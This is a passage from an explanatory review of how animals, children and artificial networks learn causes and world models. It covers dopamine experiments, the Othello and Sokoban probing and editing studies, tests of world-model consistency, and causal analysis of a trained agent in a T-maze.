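Simulations of feature-based successor learning in longer tasks show the same thing. With a single chain, the simulated agents eventually earned the same reward whether the chain had one step or four. With two parallel chains they earned less, and the shortfall grew with the number of steps. Agents with a built-in correction that ignored false links did about as well with two chains as with one. The false links also tied predictions to particular combinations of features, so the uncorrected agents did worse when familiar features appeared in new pairs.

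People may avoid some of these errors because they know what kinds of things tend to cause others. A preregistered experiment tested this with 100 people who played the owners of a robot factory. On each of 72 training trials, they saw a target robot and assembled a "builder" robot from two parts, choosing one of two options for each. The builder then produced a new robot with two parts, and the player earned a point for each part that matched the target. Each builder part determined one part of the new robot, but players saw both of the new robot's parts appear together.

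For half of the players, each builder part produced a part of the same kind, so antennas produced antennas and heads produced heads. For the other half, the true links always crossed between kinds, for example from antennas to arms. The false links in this group also crossed between kinds, so the parts' prior meanings did not help players tell true links from false ones.

When the links made sense, players' choices depended more on true links relative to false ones (estimated difference 0.875, 95% interval 0.17 to 1.56). (The researchers call the influence of true links "weaker" in this group in their written results, but this must be a slip, because the estimate is positive, they interpret it as a bias towards true links, and they use a positive sign for the same thing in their other analyses.) Players in this group also depended less on how often they had practised a target, as one would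 expect if they had stored fewer false links.

The benefit was limited, however. Both groups did about equally well with new combinations of parts in the 144 test trials, where having fewer false links should have helped. The researchers also fitted a model with an adjustable preference for true links and found no difference in that preference between the groups. The feature-based model best described only 46% of the players, and random choice best described 24%. In simulations with 1,080 training trials instead of 72, agents with a weak preference for true links did generalise worse, so the experiment may have been too short or too simple to reveal this effect in people.

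Prior meaning helped here because the experimenters had made the true links agree with it, but it can't replace testing the links. Players could also separate the links by keeping one builder part and changing the other. A learner that noticed which part of the product changed could have found the true links within a few trials, whatever the parts looked like.

### Looking back from a reward

Some neuroscientists think that animals generally learn about rewards by looking back at what came before them, just as rats do when they hear a tone and think of the light that usually precedes it. Their theory challenges the standard account of dopamine, a chemical messenger the brain releases in response to rewards and to cues that predict them. On that account, dopamine signals a prediction error, the same quantity that corrects stored values in temporal-difference learning.

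The rival model is called ANCCR, short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". As Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, explain it, an animal can learn to predict a reward by looking back in time for its potential causes. Each cue leaves a memory trace that fades. The model keeps a predecessor representation, M(cue ← reward), which is the average strength of the cue's trace at the moments when rewards arrive. It compares this with the average strength of the trace at all times:

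contingency(cue ← reward) = M(cue ← reward) − M(cue ← any time).

A positive contingency means that the cue comes before rewards more often than chance would predict. To decide what to expect after a cue, the animal has to turn the backward relation into a forward one, which it does with Bayes' rule:

P(cue → reward) = P(cue ← reward) × P(reward) / P(cue).

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every reward follows a cue, so the backward probability, that a cue came before a given reward, is 100%. Cues are ten times as common as rewards, so the forward probability, that a reward follows a given cue, is 100% × 1/10, or 10%. The full model combines the backward and forward contingencies and adjusts the result for what other events already explain.

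Floeder and colleagues confirmed the backward-looking model's prediction that dopamine would rise steadily as a reward approached only when the pauses between trials were short and a changing tone signalled that the reward was getting closer. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave mice a tone followed by sugar water, with either one or ten minutes between trials. The mice with ten-minute pauses learned after about 9 pairings and the others after about 94, so both groups needed roughly the same total time. The backward-looking model explains this naturally. Temporal-difference models don't predict it because their learning rate is usually a free parameter, though one could presumably add a rule that ties the learning rate to the time between rewards.

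Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) found evidence against it in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained mice to expect a reward after a cue, then added rewards that did not follow that cue. When the added rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in anticipation after the original cue, and their dopamine response to it shrank. When another cue announced the added rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed.

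This is a problem for a purely backward-looking model. Suppose ten rewards follow the original cue and the experimenter adds ten more. The original cue now precedes only half of the rewards, whether or not a second cue signals the new ones, so the backward contingency should fall equally in both conditions. A forward-looking learner can treat the conditions differently. Unsignaled rewards raise the reward it expects between cues, so the original cue increases that expectation by less. If a second cue signals the extra rewards, the learner can attribute them to that cue.

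Jeong and colleagues reply that mice may partly treat two cues for the same reward as one. If every reward still follows some cue, the shared memory that "cues come before rewards" remains intact and maintains the response to the original cue. Unannounced rewards weaken the shared memory too. As evidence, they note that the mice in Qian and colleagues' experiment learned the second cue unusually fast. This explanation is plausible, but they added it to the model after the results were known, and they acknowledge that ANCCR doesn't produce such generalisation by itself.

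Their own experiments are more persuasive because they tested new predictions. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar water half the time. One group then heard A without reward until they stopped responding to it. A second group had the same unrewarded A trials, mixed with B trials that still brought rewards. Later the researchers stopped rewarding both tones for a while, then restored the original rule. The first group started licking to A again within a few trials. The second group took as long to relearn as it had to learn the first time, and 40% of its mice never relearned. According to ANCCR, only the second group had lost the memory of A, because only those mice had received rewards without hearing A first. When the researchers suppressed dopamine at the moment of those rewards, the memory survived.

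In another group, the rewarded B trials began only after five days of unrewarded A trials, more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to A. The memory of A still disappeared. This result counts against theories in which an animal decides whether to preserve a memory while its response is fading, and is strong evidence that rewards trigger some kind of learning about the cues that did or did not come before them.

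The stored quantity is still not causal in Pearl's sense. In the timer world, where a hidden timer lights the lamp and later sounds the buzzer, the lamp lights before every buzz but on only 10% of trials overall. A simple version of the contingency is therefore 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the same as in the world where the lamp triggers the buzzer. Adjusting for other events would help only if the animal could perceive the timer. ANCCR's notion of a cause is closer to Granger causality, with a correction for chance and for other recorded events.

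Looking backwards doesn't add causal information either. If μ(s) is the long-run frequency of state s under a fixed policy, the expected discounted number of past visits to s, for an agent now in s′, is

N(s ← s′) = μ(s)M(s,s′)/μ(s′).

Anyone who knows how often each state occurs can compute the predecessor representation from the successor representation, and the reverse. The two differ in when they change and in which questions can be answered quickly from them, and these differences can greatly affect behaviour. But two worlds that produce the same observations will have the same successor representation and the same predecessor representation.

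The memory-erasure result even counts against the idea that the mice store a causal model. If tones A and B each produce rewards through their own mechanism, a reward after B is no evidence about whether A works, so a learner with a separate rule for each mechanism would not change its rule for A. The mice behaved as if they stored the share of rewards that follow A, which necessarily falls when more rewards follow B.

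### How children and adults choose interventions

The mice never controlled the tones, so these experiments can't show whether mice distinguish seeing from doing. Young children apparently do, in one respect. Yiu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 24-month-olds watched a hand push a toy car into two blocks, one of which made a light come on. The toddlers then used the correct block to turn on the light themselves. Other toddlers saw the car move on its own. They looked towards the light, which suggests they had learned to expect it, but they didn't try to produce it. Children start to act on mere correlations at around the age of four.

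The toddlers who only watched could predict the light but did not use the prediction to act. This may not be a mistake, because when a car moves by itself, a hidden cause may produce both the movement and the light. That is less likely when a person pushes the car.

Yiu and colleagues think that empowerment, the internal reward for making outcomes depend on actions, helps explain how people learn about causes. In the usual formal definition, the empowerment of a situation is

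max over p(a) of I(A; O),

where A is the action, O is the outcome, I is their mutual information, and p(a) is how often the agent takes each action. It is high when the agent can produce many different outcomes and each action reliably produces its own. A dimmer therefore offers more empowerment than an ordinary light switch. A dial that sets the brightness at random offers none.

Babies seem to enjoy this kind of control. When experimenters tied a ribbon from a mobile to a three-month-old's foot, the baby kicked to make the mobile move. In a more recent version, babies alternated between kicking and keeping still. The mobile moves less this way, but alternating is a good way to find out whether the kicks cause the movement.

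Yiu and colleagues tested the idea in 80 older children, aged five to ten, and 120 adults. They showed participants three machines that each turned a star into another star and had a small, a medium and a large slot. The first machine always produced stars of the same size. In the second, the size of the slot determined the size of the star. The third produced stars of random sizes. If the user picks each slot equally often, the mutual information between slot size and the size of the star produced is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for the second machine and zero for the other two.

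The participants then had to make new things. Asked for an extra small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults picked a new, extra small slot on the second machine, where guessing among the machines would give 33%. They also did better than chance when the machines made hats instead of stars, or light bulbs that varied in brightness. For making new kinds of things at work, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults would keep the second machine. Only 20% of the children and about 7% of the adults would keep the random one. (The paper gives 66.7% for the adults, which is impossible alongside the 75% and is probably a misplaced decimal point.)

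In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults tried out the machines themselves. One machine let them control the size of the stars while brightness varied at random, and another did the reverse. When the goal was an extra large star, 46% of the children and 63% of the adults chose the correct slot out of eight. Results were similar for an extra bright star. Many participants could therefore separate the feature they controlled from one that merely changed at the same time, which is difficult for the feature-based successor learner.

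These choices required more than a table of past actions and outcomes, since such a table has no row for an unused slot. But it is easy to guess that larger slots go with larger stars, so adding a general sense of similarity could have been enough. Also, nothing confounded the choice of slot, so the correlation between slot and star was the causal effect. A learner that ignored the difference between seeing and doing would therefore have made the same predictions.

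It is also unclear whether the participants were seeking empowerment. In most of the tasks they had to make something specific, and the second machine was usually the best tool for it. Asking which machine they would keep just to play with is a better test, because it sets no goal. On that question, 59% of the adults chose the second machine, but the children chose all three about equally often.

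## Probes, edits and consistency checks on trained networks

Experimenters have to infer from behaviour what a rat or a child has stored. With an artificial network, they can also read every internal number, change some of them and see what the network does next. They have mostly examined networks that were trained only to predict the next event or to collect rewards, and were not designed to contain a model of the world.

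### A board inside a network that saw only moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on records of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The records listed only the squares played, such as C5 or E3, with no rules or description of the board.

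One copy of the network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 tournament games. After training on random games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

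To test whether the network represents the board, they recorded its activations, the numbers each of its eight layers passes to the next. They then trained a probe to predict from one layer's activations whether a given square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares for the network trained on random games and 9.4% for the one trained on tournament games. The same kind of probe was wrong on at least 25% of squares for an untrained network.

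These probes were small networks themselves. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of activations, never got below 20% error. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a linear probe works if it labels each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found similar board features in seven language models trained on the game, as reported in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*.

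Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the board, by editing it:

1. They ran the network on part of a game, as far as the fourth layer, and had the probe read the board.
2. They picked one square, for example a white disc on E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe read it as black. Each adjustment followed the rule x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, where x is the list of activations, α a step size and L the probe's error measured against the edited board.
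3. They ran the next layer. Because it also draws on activations from earlier moves, it partly restored the old board, so they repeated the edit there and at every later layer.
4. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

With the edit, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, compared with 2.68 without it. The edits worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce (0.06 mistakes against 2.59). This is the most convincing result in the paper, since the network can't have matched these boards to memorized games.

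So the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves. But the test covers only the step from a board to its legal moves, and doesn't directly show how the network gets from one board and a move to the next board. Richens and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues use "world model" to mean a representation of the present state, whereas in reinforcement learning the term means something that predicts the next state.

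### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned to solve these puzzles by trial and error over 250 million moves, without a built-in model or planning procedure. Its network has three layers, each with 32 activations per grid square, and updates the layers three times before every move.

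Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether and in which direction the agent would later push a box off it, and whether and from which side the agent would step onto it. A probe given only the 32 activations at that square did far better than one given the puzzle itself.

Together, the answers for all the squares formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, the routes became more accurate as the network kept updating.

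For the edits, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. A linear probe has a list of 32 weights for each possible answer, and adding that list to a square's activations raises the probe's score for that answer. They added the list for "never" along the short route and the list for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the edit as a success if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route.

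| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, with random edits | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, with random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The edits show that the agent's behaviour depends on these internal routes. But the routes are forecasts of what the agent itself will do, so if its policy changed, the correct probe labels would change too, even though boxes would still move in the same way. In this respect the routes are more like entries in the successor table M than like a transition model.

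The evidence for a transition model comes from the network's connections. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with the same design and found that they could read its routes without a probe. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one activation per square. Of the 96 channels, 59 carried information about routes. When the researchers erased the information stored in these channels between moves, the agent's success rate fell by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 11%.

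The connections between the route channels copy a "push right" signal one square to the right, a "push down" signal one square down, and so on. Walls and other obstacles add a negative signal, which travels back along a blocked route and erases its last few steps. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these connections as part of a learned transition model because they encode how each action changes a position. When the researchers strengthened the connections by 40%, the agent solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 grid, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 grids.

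This agent therefore encodes single steps in its connections and long-run predictions in its activity, as does the recurrent network of Fang and colleagues. The agent's design probably helped it learn such a general rule, since it forces the network to use the same connections at every square. A network without that constraint might not learn one.

### Treating the same state alike

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test a network's states without looking inside it. Their compression test uses taxi routes that lead to the same corner. The same turns are possible from there, so a network with a correct map should allow the same continuations after each route. Their distinction test uses routes that lead to different corners. Some sequence of turns must be possible from one corner and not from the other, and the network should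 allow it only after the route to the first. Predictive state representations rest on the same idea, that a state is defined by what can follow it.

Checking only a model's next step is not enough to show that it tracks the underlying state. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that always assigns equal probability to all seven columns suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions, yet it keeps no record of the board.

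The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and samples 30 continuations from the network after the first. The network rejects a continuation if it gives any step a probability below 1%, and the pair fails if the network rejects any of the 30 after the second history. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are possible after the first but not after the second. Recall is the share of these that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.

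They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east". They trained one network on only shortest routes, another on shortest routes under varying simulated traffic, and a third on random routes. They also tested the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The first two figures for Othello in the table come from Li and colleagues.

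| Training data | Top prediction is legal | Probe is correct | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Routes with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random taxi routes | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Tournament Othello | 95% | 91% of squares | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Random Othello | 99.99% | 98% of squares | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route on 97% of new trips. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of its moves with random legal turns, it gave valid directions on only 8% of trips. The network trained on random routes still succeeded on 97% of trips when they replaced half of its moves.

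They also drew the map that best fitted the directions from the random-route network. The map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or would have had to pass over other streets. Correct directions with random errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate map, so the network's mistakes were not just random errors.

A network can score low even if it represents the game correctly, because the tests treat unlikely moves as if the network represented them as impossible. A network that predicts expert play should give terrible moves a very low probability, even if it represents them as legal. Two tournament games that reach the same board through different moves may also give different evidence about the players' skill, in which case a good predictor should make different predictions for them.

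This can't be the whole explanation for the tournament network, though. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones, it produced a fully legal game only 5% of the time, compared with 97% for the network trained on random games.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating, but scored only 0.21 on compression. It often judged a further clue possible after one set of clues but impossible after an equivalent set. The best compression score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. Current models are much stronger, so these results mainly show that a model can solve a puzzle without consistently tracking the puzzle's state.

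### How one network can pass a probe and fail these checks

A probe tests whether the state is present in the activations, while the compression test checks whether the network's output depends on anything else about the past. For example, a taxi network might store both the current corner and the street it arrived by, and use both to choose the next turn. A probe could read the corner perfectly, but the network would still treat two arrivals at the same corner differently if they came by different streets.

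Small errors also add up. A network that misjudges 1% of steps at random will make at least one mistake in 33% of 40-step continuations, and one rejected continuation is enough to fail a pair. The random-route network scored 100% on compression when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next step and 50% when they compared full continuations, so the lower score doesn't mean that half of its map is wrong.

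The networks that did best on these tests had learned from random behaviour. Shortest routes alone provide little evidence about what happens after a wrong turn. Similarly, a successor representation has little or no information about exits that its policy never takes.

### What a network assumes on a new task

A network could also represent the state well enough for its original task but be unable to use that representation for another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this with an "inductive bias probe" in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They train the network further on a few examples from a new task, then look at how it generalises. If it has learned the right states, it should treat two inputs alike when they correspond to the same state, even though the examples are too few to determine the answer.

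Their main example is astronomy. Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits, but it took Newton to explain the orbits by a force:

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of positions at regular intervals. It predicted the positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (an R² of 1 means perfect prediction).

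In Newtonian mechanics, the state of an orbiting system consists of its bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples, in which the answer was a simple function of this state. They retrained a separate copy of the network on each dataset. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

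They also retrained the network to predict the force itself, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which includes neither the sun's mass nor the distance. When the search was run on a simpler predictor that received the true state, it found Newton's law every time.

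The network couldn't have learned a planet's mass from the positions, because in the simulation planets don't affect each other and a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Part of this test may therefore seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues largely dealt with this problem by including two true force values from each test orbit in the retraining data, so the network only had to learn how the force changes with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion, and the formula was still wrong.

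They then tested five types of network on Othello by giving each board a random label, 0 or 1, and retraining the networks on a few examples. One score measures how consistently a network labels different games that lead to the same board, and the other measures how well it separates different boards. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62. One with no prior Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello had not improved either score.

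Different boards often allow the same legal moves, and the trained networks tended to give such boards the same label. When Vafa and colleagues retrained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board with the same legal moves as the true one. The network seems to have learned as much of the board as it needed for its original task.

This is consistent with the earlier results, where edits to the board representation changed the predicted moves and the random-game network passed the 2024 tests. Those experiments all tested predictions about legal moves. The newer test measures what further training can easily use, which depends on the training method as well as on what the network has stored. A poor score therefore suggests that the network's knowledge won't transfer well, but doesn't show that the network lacks a board representation. Among the networks compared, those with better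 scores were also better at learning new tasks, such as judging which colour had more discs.

### Why information in the data may not enter a network

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, separates three questions about a piece of information: whether the training signals could identify it, whether it enters the network's internal state, and, if several sources could supply it, which source the network uses.

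In the main experiment, four slowly changing numbers determined part of an image, and a large irrelevant pattern changed at the same time. A linear probe could read the four numbers from the image fairly well (R² of about 0.85). Vakalis then trained a model of the kind used in reinforcement learning, which reconstructs images and predicts rewards or values. When the model had to predict a single weighted sum of the four numbers as its value, a probe recovered the four numbers from its internal state with an R² of only 0.10. The R² was 0.765 when the model had to predict all four.

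Vakalis notes that this comparison isn't decisive, because the two versions also differed in how they made their predictions. A second experiment kept the prediction method fixed and varied the number of independent sums from one to four. The model learned as many of the numbers as there were sums. Giving a single sum more weight in training didn't make the model learn a second number, and shuffling the targets removed the effect.

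This is a serious limitation for a learner that stores values. A single reward gives it one sum to predict, which may leave out most of what matters for other rewards. Successor features give it several independent predictions to learn, so by the same logic the network should encode more of the state, but the experiment used the numbers themselves as targets, not their discounted future totals. In another environment, where each image showed all four numbers clearly, the model learned them just by reconstructing images, and a single reward was enough.

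A model can fail to encode even information that would improve its predictions. In a further experiment, which Vakalis calls exploratory, a hidden number controlled how strongly each image resembled the one before. A simple calculation on pairs of successive images recovered the number with an R² of 0.81, but probes found no trace of it in the model. Keeping track of it would have reduced the training error by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis made the model predict the number directly, a probe recovered it with an R² of 0.78.

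Probe results also depend partly on chance. In a borderline setting, Vakalis trained 20 copies of one model in the same way, and a probe detected the variable of interest in nine of them. Probing one trained network may be weak evidence of what the training method usually produces.

### Accurate states with inaccurate dynamics

Some agents have an explicit world model, trained to predict how an internal summary of the state will change after each action. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested whether three such systems (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) predict these changes correctly in simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a moving cart.

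The latent rollout consistency test starts from one internal state and has the model predict its internal states many steps ahead, using only the actions. It then compares these predictions with the internal states the model computes from the actual observations. A faithful model scores 100% however many steps ahead it predicts. It must also give different internal states to different real states, because internal states that were all the same would be easy to predict.

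Probes can completely miss errors in how a model predicts the next state. In one demonstration, researchers gave a planner the true state of the cart and pole but added noise to the rules it used to predict the next state. The planner performed worse, but a probe for the current state still scored perfectly.

The trained agents had similar problems. TD-MPC2's consistency after ten steps was 97% when it learned the pole task from the true state, but only 30% when it learned from camera images, although it could still do the task. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of the agent that predict rewards and values and choose actions, and planned with the world model alone, performance dropped sharply. So even when an agent contains an explicit world model, much of its success can come from something else, possibly the kind of stored value that a model-free learner uses.

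One cause was that a single image doesn't show how fast things are moving. Adding the true velocities raised TD-MPC2's consistency from 30% to 81% but lowered DreamerV3's. Another cause was the form of the information. Scrambling the true state reversibly made the information harder to use without losing any of it, and LeWM could do the task after one round of scrambling but not after two.

The tasks are small and deterministic, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present the results as counterexamples, not as a claim about all world models. The results show that neither task success nor a good probe score establishes that an agent's transition model is accurate.

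### Does the probe do the work?

Training a probe requires someone to supply the correct answers. Richens and colleagues, whose own method uses only the agent's choices, object that this can leave it unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe or in both. For example, a probe powerful enough to invert a successor table M would output the transition probabilities T^π, even though the learner never computes them.

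In Othello, the list of moves determines the board, so a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the board from the moves alone. The comparison with an untrained network shows that the probe Li and colleagues used wasn't that powerful, but it could still have assembled the board from pieces that the trained network provided. Linear probes can do less of this assembly, and reading individual channels, as Taufeeque and colleagues did, involves even less.

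The choice of labels is a further problem. Vafa and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that if several different descriptions of the state can be read from the same activations, a probe can't show which one the network uses. Edits help, because changing a description the network doesn't use should have no effect.

### What an edit assumes

Researchers usually conclude that a network uses an internal model if, after they edit its internal representation, it behaves as though the world had changed in the same way. Richens and colleagues argue that this risks circular reasoning. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that an agent that responds well to enough interventions must have a causal model, so anyone who assumes the agent responds this way is already assuming that it has one.

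The objection is right about any study that assumes sensible responses, but Li and colleagues and Bush and colleagues measured the responses. Their edits could have failed, as the random edits usually did. The theorem's premise also covers far more interventions than the ones they tested, which changed single squares on a board or diverted an agent to a longer route.

A more serious limitation is that an edit intervenes on the network, not on the world. A network could learn to predict a lamp and a buzzer from observations of either the trigger world, where the lamp sets off the buzzer, or the timer world, where a hidden timer causes both. The observations are the same in both worlds, so the same training would produce the same network. If a researcher then finds the activation that represents "lamp lit" and switches it on, the network will presumably predict a buzz.

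That prediction is correct in both worlds when the lamp lights by itself. When someone lights the lamp by hand, it is correct in the trigger world but wrong nine times out of ten in the timer world. The edit shows that the network uses its lamp variable to predict the buzzer, but it can't show that the network represents whether the lamp causes the buzzer.

This problem doesn't arise in Othello or Sokoban because the visible state and the next move fully determine what happens next, so there are no hidden common causes. The results from these games are good evidence that networks can learn to represent states and, in Sokoban, some of the effects of actions. They don't show how a network would handle a confounder.

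### Probing and editing a successor representation

The same methods could be applied to a learner that stores successor features. Such a learner computes values as V = Mr, so changing an entry of M for a rewarded state must change a value. An edit that alters the learner's choices would therefore confirm only that it follows its decision rule.

Editing one step and looking for effects on earlier states would be more informative. Suppose a researcher reroutes state 3 in the two-chain world. Editing row 3 of a stored table will leave the value of state 1 unchanged, as happened with the crossed routes, but editing a connection in a network like that of Fang and colleagues will change the value of state 1 too.

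This test could distinguish the two kinds of storage even when their unedited outputs are identical. In a large network, though, a researcher would first have to find the activations or connections that represent the step from state 3, then check that the edit changed nothing else.

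## Tests in which an artificial agent must discover causes by acting

The Othello and Sokoban networks never had to account for a hidden common cause. Researchers can build one into a task and let the agent experiment, so that its score depends on distinguishing causes from correlations.

### Training across many small causal graphs

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, did this with a recurrent network that they trained by model-free reinforcement learning. Each episode used a different causal graph of five variables, one of which the network never saw. A variable's value was the sum of its parents' values, each multiplied by 1 or −1, plus a little noise. An episode had two parts:

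1. The network had four steps to gather information. In the main version, it chose a visible variable at each step, set it to 5 and saw the values of the others.
2. In a final quiz, the environment set one visible variable to −5 and told the network which one. The network then picked a variable and received its value as a reward.

After training, the researchers froze the network's connections, so it could store what it learned about a new graph only in its activity. They then tested it on 408 graphs that had not appeared in training, even under different variable labels.

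The quiz penalises agents that confuse observing a value with setting it. Suppose A affects B with weight −1 and, apart from noise, nothing else affects either. An agent that observes B at −5 should expect A to be about 2.5, since A and the noise probably contributed equally to such an extreme value. But if the environment sets B to −5, A stays near 0.

In one version, the network could not intervene and saw only samples in which a variable of its choice happened to equal 5. It still earned more reward than a calculation that used the exact correlations but treated the quiz intervention as an observation (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵). The advantage appeared only when the quiz variable had a parent, which is when observing a variable's value and setting it lead to different predictions.

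The design made this easier because arrows in every graph ran only from lower-numbered to higher-numbered variables, so the network could learn the causal order once, during training. With a known order and no hidden common cause, correlations are enough to work out the effects of interventions.

When the quiz variable shared a hidden cause with another variable, networks that could intervene did better than those that could only observe (p = 10⁻⁵). But they didn't need a causal graph to do so, only a table of each action's effects. Four steps are enough to set each visible variable once, and because effects are linear, setting a variable to −5 has the opposite effect of setting it to 5. The network only had to remember which variable fell furthest when it set the quiz variable to 5.

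In the last version, the networks had to answer a counterfactual question about which variable would have been highest in the previous step if the intervention had been different. The environment reused that step's noise, which the networks exploited only where two variables would otherwise have tied. The question had a definite answer because every graph combined causes and noise in the same way, whereas counterfactuals are usually ambiguous even for a learner that knows every effect of its actions. If a variable's parents add up to 5 and its value is 5.1, the noise must be 0.1. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in training, holding the noise fixed so that an agent can separate the effect of its action from luck.

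These results show that "model-free" describes a network's training and doesn't limit what the network can compute afterwards. Dayan's learner, by contrast, has a fixed rule for using its table, and practice changes only the numbers in it. The results don't show, however, that the network contained a graph.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Dasgupta and colleagues' networks acted during training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to experiment just by imitating recordings. The recordings showed an expert program facing a new graph of five variables each time. The program set each variable in turn to see what happened, then chose the best intervention for a given goal, such as making variable E as large as possible.

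In the recordings, variable D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the test graphs it was on the strongest causal path to E. The agent still earned close to the best possible reward, so it must have discovered the new link from its own experiments. Follow-up tests showed that the agent had to intervene at this stage rather than only watch.

Lampinen and colleagues also checked whether the agent was using a shortcut. One possible shortcut was to repeat whichever intervention had changed the goal variable most, reversing it if the change was downwards, much like the table that would pass the earlier quiz. The agent's choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched this shortcut or any of three others. In a larger version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on just those five, even in combinations not in the recordings.

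Imitation worked here because the expert had no private information and learned what it needed from experiments the agent could repeat. The caretaker could see the hidden timer, so an agent that imitated the caretaker would learn to press the switch without being able to tell when pressing was followed by a buzz.

Explanations can supply information that the recordings lack. In another task, the rewarded object was always unique in shape, colour and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and agents trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture.

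The last experiment used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict the next word. Its prompt contained four worked examples of finding which feature earned a reward. In these examples the answer was always one of two features. Chinchilla could then handle cases where the answer was the third feature, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

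Lampinen and colleagues conclude that written reports of experiments may be enough to teach a model strategies for finding causes. But the model must still act to learn how a particular new system works.

### Experimenting on the agent

An agent can also do well in a task with a built-in confounder by relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to check whether a trained agent does this. An analyst puts the agent in a simulator that can rewind a run, change one thing and let the agent continue. The analyst then fits a causal model to the results, with the agent's choice as one of the variables.

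The first example is a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end of the crossbar and a floor of either grass or sand. Agent A trained in mazes where the type of floor always indicated the side with the pill, and agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill location. Both agents nearly always find the pill in mazes like those agent A trained in. The analyst then changes either the floor or the pill's location while keeping the other fixed.

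| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill is on the left and nobody has interfered | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Goes left when the analyst puts the pill on the left | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Goes to the side that the floor used to indicate, after the analyst sets the floor | about 99% | about 50% |

The second row comes from the formula

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) P(floor),

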